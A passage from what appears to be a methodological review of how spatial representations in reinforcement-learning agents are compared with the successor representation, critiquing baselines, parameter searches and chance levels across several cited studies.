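The task doesn't determine how quickly the path-distance kernel should fall off, so Fang and Rajan used the best-fitting γ, which was 0.8 for the grid. This is a sensible way to describe the network's spatial scale, but it means the reported score is the highest of those obtained with several values of γ.

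To show how much this choice can matter, we calculated the linear CKA between γ^D and each of two simple codes on the open 5-by-5 grid. The table gives the results.

| Code | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| One-hot | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Suppose an agent gets its best score, 0.90, at γ = 0.8, and a researcher then scores every surrogate at the same γ. A surrogate that resembles the coordinate code gets 0.88 and appears to fit worse than the agent. If the researcher had chosen the best γ for the surrogate too, it would have scored at least 0.92, which is higher than the agent's score.

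A valid null distribution therefore requires running the whole search again on surrogate data. In this study, that would mean creating surrogates for all 100 environments, computing their overall alignment at every γ, keeping the highest value, and repeating this with new surrogates.

The scores also depend on the range of γ searched. When γ is near 0, the kernel and the SR are both almost the identity matrix, so a search that includes very small values can give a near-perfect score to a network that only tells positions apart.

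#### Uncorrelated observations

Fang and Rajan also trained networks on observations without spatial correlation. They ran this check mainly on tree mazes, where the agent starts at a root and chooses between two branches at each fork. The full maze has seven layers and 127 positions.

The check is especially useful for the tree mazes because their original observations were correlated according to path distance, which also defines the reference. With uncorrelated observations, the first layer still roughly separated the two main branches, although the finer branching was less clear. The network can therefore learn the coarse layout from its moves alone. This makes a similar explanation more plausible for the grid, but doesn't show how much of the grid's score would remain with uncorrelated observations.

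The researchers call the alignment score imperfect and suggest using other measures alongside it. When they removed all information about rewards from the tree mazes, the score changed noticeably, but plots of the first two principal components still showed the same branches. The plots could also be misleading, since two components may leave out the part of the activity that changed.

### Successor features before and after training

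*Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) compared agents with the SR more directly. Its agents learn successor features, which extend the SR to environments with too many states to list. Successor features hold the expected discounted sum of learned features of the states the agent will encounter, rather than expected visits to each position.

A network that learns features and their discounted future sums together can reach zero prediction error without distinguishing any states. This happens when every state has the feature value (1 − γ)c, where c is a constant, because every discounted sum is then c. Chua and colleagues avoid this in their agent, Simple SF, by training the successor features to predict the value of each action, while a separate set of weights learns to predict rewards from the current features.

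The tests used two 10-by-10 grid worlds with inner walls. The agent received images of either the whole grid or only its own surroundings. For each position and direction the agent could face, Spearman correlation measured the similarity between the learned successor features and the successor representation calculated from the agent's policy. The correlations were computed before and after training, so the untrained network serves as the baseline.

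These are the average correlations for the room with a central wall, where the "before" values for the full view of the combined-loss and orthogonality agents are the "after" values minus the reported gains:

| Agent | Partial view, before | Partial view, after | Full view, before | Full view, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple SF | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Combined losses | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
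| Orthogonality constraint | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

The trained Simple SF agent scores about the same with a partial or full view, but training contributes much more to the score with a full view. The untrained network reaches three quarters of the final correlation with a partial view and a third with a full view.

Another baseline is an agent whose underlying features are random and stay fixed during training. It scores 0.29 with a partial view, close to Simple SF's 0.32, but only 0.06 with a full view. The partial-view result is therefore weak evidence that learning good features brings an agent closer to the SR, while the full-view result is much better evidence.

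In Chua and colleagues' results for a partial view of this room, the agent with combined losses has a correlation of 0.34, which is higher than Simple SF's, and a gain of 0.13, compared with 0.07 for Simple SF. They nevertheless describe Simple SF as having the highest correlation and the greatest improvement. In the other room, Simple SF does have the highest partial-view correlation, 0.34, up from 0.26 before training.

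A close match with the SR also does not guarantee good performance. With a full view, the agent with the orthogonality constraint has a slightly higher correlation with the SR than Simple SF does, but Chua and colleagues report that such constraints can impede learning of the task.

#### Maps of the correlation

The correlation varies widely between positions, which the averages do not show. For Simple SF with a partial view of the central-wall room, the gain of 0.07 has a standard deviation of 0.10, so training probably lowered the correlation at some positions. Chua and colleagues also map the correlation at every position. In one map, for the agent with random features in the other room, the correlation is near zero at some positions and above 0.4 at others.

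Such maps could help separate the SR from distance, because the two differ most near walls. If an agent had learned only a smooth map of the room, its correlation with the SR should be lower beside a wall than in open space. To test this, a researcher would also need to map the agent's correlation with a distance kernel, since the SR may simply be harder to match near walls.

Chua and colleagues also trained a nonlinear decoder to reconstruct the SR from the successor features, and Simple SF had low errors with both views. This is weaker evidence for the SR itself because a sufficiently flexible decoder can recover the SR from any code that differs between positions, just as linear regression can from full-rank activity. The errors would be more informative if they were measured at positions left out of the decoder's training.

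The full-view correlations show that training brought the network closer to the SR. The before-and-after comparison does not test whether an equally smooth agent without predictions would have improved as much.

### Symmetric positions in a labyrinth

Smoothness is less of a problem when the hypothesis predicts similar representations at distant positions. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) tested such a hypothesis in a labyrinth where the agent must make six left-or-right choices to reach a goal.

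Their reference matrix groups positions by the symmetries of the task. For example, in a square of four cells with a goal in one corner, the two cells next to the goal are mirror images, so swapping them and the corresponding moves leaves the problem unchanged. Many positions in different branches of the labyrinth are equivalent for the same reason.

Halvagal and colleagues compared two learning methods, DQN and PPO, in networks with the same architecture apart from their outputs. DQN learns the value of each action and uses those values to choose. PPO adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. After training, they computed the cosine similarity between the network's activity at every pair of positions, then averaged it over symmetric pairs and over pairs with the same best action. Their baselines were the average over all pairs and the same averages before training.

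DQN's activity was similar at symmetric positions but not at positions with the same best action, and PPO's was the reverse. The similarities appear as graphs without a permutation test, but the contrast between the two methods is still informative. Cells along a corridor are close together and often have the same best action, so smoothness alone could raise the average similarity of same-action pairs. It would not explain why DQN, with the same input and a nearly identical network, shows the opposite pattern.

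The two groupings partly overlap. Only 2.4% of all pairs are symmetric, while 30% have the same best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also have the same best action, but only 5% of same-action pairs are symmetric. DQN's small increase for same-action pairs could therefore be a side effect of its response to symmetry, but this could not explain PPO's large increase.

DQN and PPO also collect their training data differently, so Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent, SARSA(n), which learns values like DQN but collects data like PPO. It resembled DQN in a smaller labyrinth, which suggests that the learning objective matters more than how the data is collected.

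This supports a claim about specific structure, though that structure is not the SR. Symmetry and value are also hard to separate here, because symmetric positions always have the same value. Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that the value function in this labyrinth groups positions the same way the symmetry does. An agent that represents only its distance from the goal could therefore pass the test.

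A test of the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on a small version of the labyrinth used a stricter baseline. It compared the similarity of symmetric positions with the average for positions at the same depth of the tree, as well as with the average over all pairs. Symmetric positions were more similar than the same-depth average when the prompt showed the labyrinth as a text diagram, but not when it listed the connections. Using the same-depth baseline for the trained agents would show how much of their similarity comes from depth alone.

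### Similarity and distance in a larger maze

A similarity matrix can also show how smooth a representation is without being compared with a reference. Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025) used one this way in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, for an agent in a simulated maze of 19 by 19 tiles. The maze's walls all look alike, so similar views do not reliably show which places are close together.

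The agent reduces each view to 16 features that are active only about 2.5% of the time. When a feature becomes active, its activity moves along a fixed chain of units, one unit per time step. This gives the agent a memory of recent landmarks. Training adjusts only the inputs to the chains and the layers that receive their output.

Lin and colleagues correlated the activity at every pair of places and averaged the correlations over all pairs with the same horizontal and vertical separation. The resulting distance kernel shows how similarity decreases with distance in each direction. They tracked the kernel through six stages of training and found some dependence on distance in every layer at every stage. This dependence became strongest in the first layer after the chains.

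The kernel measures the second claim directly. But it averages pairs of locations separated by a wall together with pairs in open space, so it cannot show whether activity changes at a wall. It also doesn't use a reference matrix, so it doesn't test whether the agent learned the successor representation.

Part of the smoothness is built into the agent. In the best-performing version, one brief input activates eight neighbouring units in a chain, and the active group moves along by one unit on each step. Two consecutive patterns therefore share seven of their eight active units, so their cosine similarity is 0.875. The similarity falls to 0.5 after four steps and zero after eight. If the agent regularly takes the same route past a landmark, nearby places along that route will have similar activity even though the chains have learned nothing.

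Lin and colleagues make a related point about the SR. Like the SR, the chains depend on the agent's policy and anticipate what comes next, but these properties come from their fixed connections. The chains receive no training signal that would teach them to predict future visits. A high SR score for this layer would therefore not show that it had learned the SR.

Another agent had a different kind of memory, an LSTM, and denser input. It also learned to reach the goal, but most of its layers had no strong relationship between similarity and distance. Only its output units developed a strong relationship, which varied considerably by direction. An agent can evidently solve this maze without a smooth map in most of its layers. Because the agents differed in both memory and input, it is unclear which difference caused this result.

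Lin and colleagues tested whether the spatial activity affected behaviour by scrambling the output weights of 32 units in the first layer after the chains. Scrambling the units that carried the most information about place lowered the success rate by 4.9% and lengthened the average route from 1,065 to 2,794 frames, while scrambling those that carried the least had no measurable effect. This shows that the agent uses the units that carry the most information about place, which no similarity score could establish.

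### Canonical correlations with whole routes

Some studies compare activity with routes instead of positions. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Jin and Jia (2025) trained an agent with a running memory in randomly generated 10-by-10 mazes, where it saw only the nine cells around it. In 10,000 new mazes, it reached the goal 96% of the time.

Jin and Jia turned each route into a 21-by-21-pixel greyscale image in which brightness fades with distance from the route. They compared these images with the agent's hidden activity by canonical correlation analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of units and the weighted sum of pixels that correlate most strongly, then repeats the search for sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The first ten correlations were all above 0.8.

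Because the method chooses the weights to maximise the correlation, unrelated data can score high too. For p units, q pixels and N independent samples of pure noise, the largest correlation ρ is approximately

ρ = √[a(1 − b)] + √[b(1 − a)], where a = p/N and b = q/N.

With 128 units and all 441 pixels, the chance level is 0.89 for 1,000 samples but 0.32 for 10,000. A correlation of 0.8 could therefore be unremarkable or very strong, depending on the number of independent samples. Reducing the images to a few principal components first would lower the chance level. Repeating similar routes would raise it because the repetitions add little independent information, and Jin and Jia deliberately sampled stable, repeated routes to get cleaner activity.

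The trained agent's routes became shorter when it returned to the start of the same maze with its memory intact, and random networks rarely showed this improvement. This behavioural difference is evidence of learning within a maze, but the canonical correlations also need to be compared with those from random networks that take the same routes and go through the same analysis.

Jin and Jia also disturbed the combinations of units most closely related to the routes. Path length doubled and the success rate fell by half. This is good evidence that the agent uses this activity. But directions, distances and learned responses could all be related to the shape of a route, so the result doesn't identify which of them the agent represents.

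### What an untrained network controls for

Luo, Mok and Love, in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, found units resembling place cells in untrained vision networks with random weights, and could also decode position from such networks. A random network keeps some of the information in its input, so its activity usually differs between places that look different. Place-like units and accurate decoding in a trained agent are therefore not enough to show that training produced a map.

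An agent's trained and untrained versions have the same architecture and number of units, and a researcher can give both the same observations. If everything else in the comparison also stays the same and the trained version scores higher, the difference must come from training. The untrained version is a necessary baseline because architecture and input alone can produce very high scores, as with the two randomised image classifiers whose ordinary CKA was 0.99.

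The baseline does not account for smoothness that develops during training. An agent might start with an unrelated activity pattern for each position and learn only the positions' coordinates. On the open 5-by-5 grid at γ = 0.8, its CKA with the SR's rows would rise from 0.63 to 0.83, although it had learned no predictions. If a second agent started with the coordinates and learned the SR exactly, its CKA would rise from 0.83 to 1.00. This gain of 0.17 is smaller than the first agent's 0.20, so the size of the gain does not show which agent learned the SR.

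Training can also have broad effects with little connection to the hypothesis. Halvagal and colleagues found that, in both DQN and PPO, similarity first increased between all pairs of positions. Each network later kept only the similarities that matched its learning objective. A researcher who compared only same-action pairs before and after the first stage would have seen an increase in both networks.

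The agent's behaviour also complicates the comparison, because an untrained agent moves almost at random while a trained one follows a few efficient routes. This difference changes the SR of the agent's own policy, so the reference may differ before and after training. If the agent has memory, the difference in routes also changes the average activity at each position. Researchers can avoid both problems by moving the two networks along the same recorded paths and scoring them against the same reference.

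One untrained network is also too few, because scores vary with the random starting weights. The researcher can test whether training raises the score consistently over several runs. To tell whether these gains reflect the SR, the researcher still needs a spatially matched null or a rival reference that the trained agent could have learned instead.

The table summarises the five agent studies in terms of the three claims introduced earlier: dependence on position, smoothness and specific structure.

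| Study | Environment | Representation and reference | Reported result | Baseline | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and Rajan | 5-by-5 grid | Transformer activity and γ^D | CKA rises with experience, γ = 0.8 | Raw observations, shorter walks | Smoothness; path distance in particular is untested |
| Chua and colleagues | 10-by-10 grids with walls | Successor features and the SR | Spearman 0.32 to 0.34 for Simple SF | Untrained network, 0.11 to 0.26 | Training brings activity closer to the SR; specific structure is untested |
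| Halvagal and colleagues | Labyrinth with six choices | DQN and PPO activity, symmetric and same-action pairs | Opposite patterns of cosine similarity | All pairs, untrained networks | Specific structure, but symmetry and value are not separated |
| Lin and colleagues | 19-by-19 maze | Activity at pairs of places, no reference matrix | Correlation falls with distance | Earlier training stages, LSTM agent | Smoothness |
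| Jin and Jia | Random 10-by-10 mazes | Hidden activity and images of routes | First ten canonical correlations above 0.8 | Random networks, for behaviour | Activity is related to routes and affects behaviour; specific spatial structure is untested |
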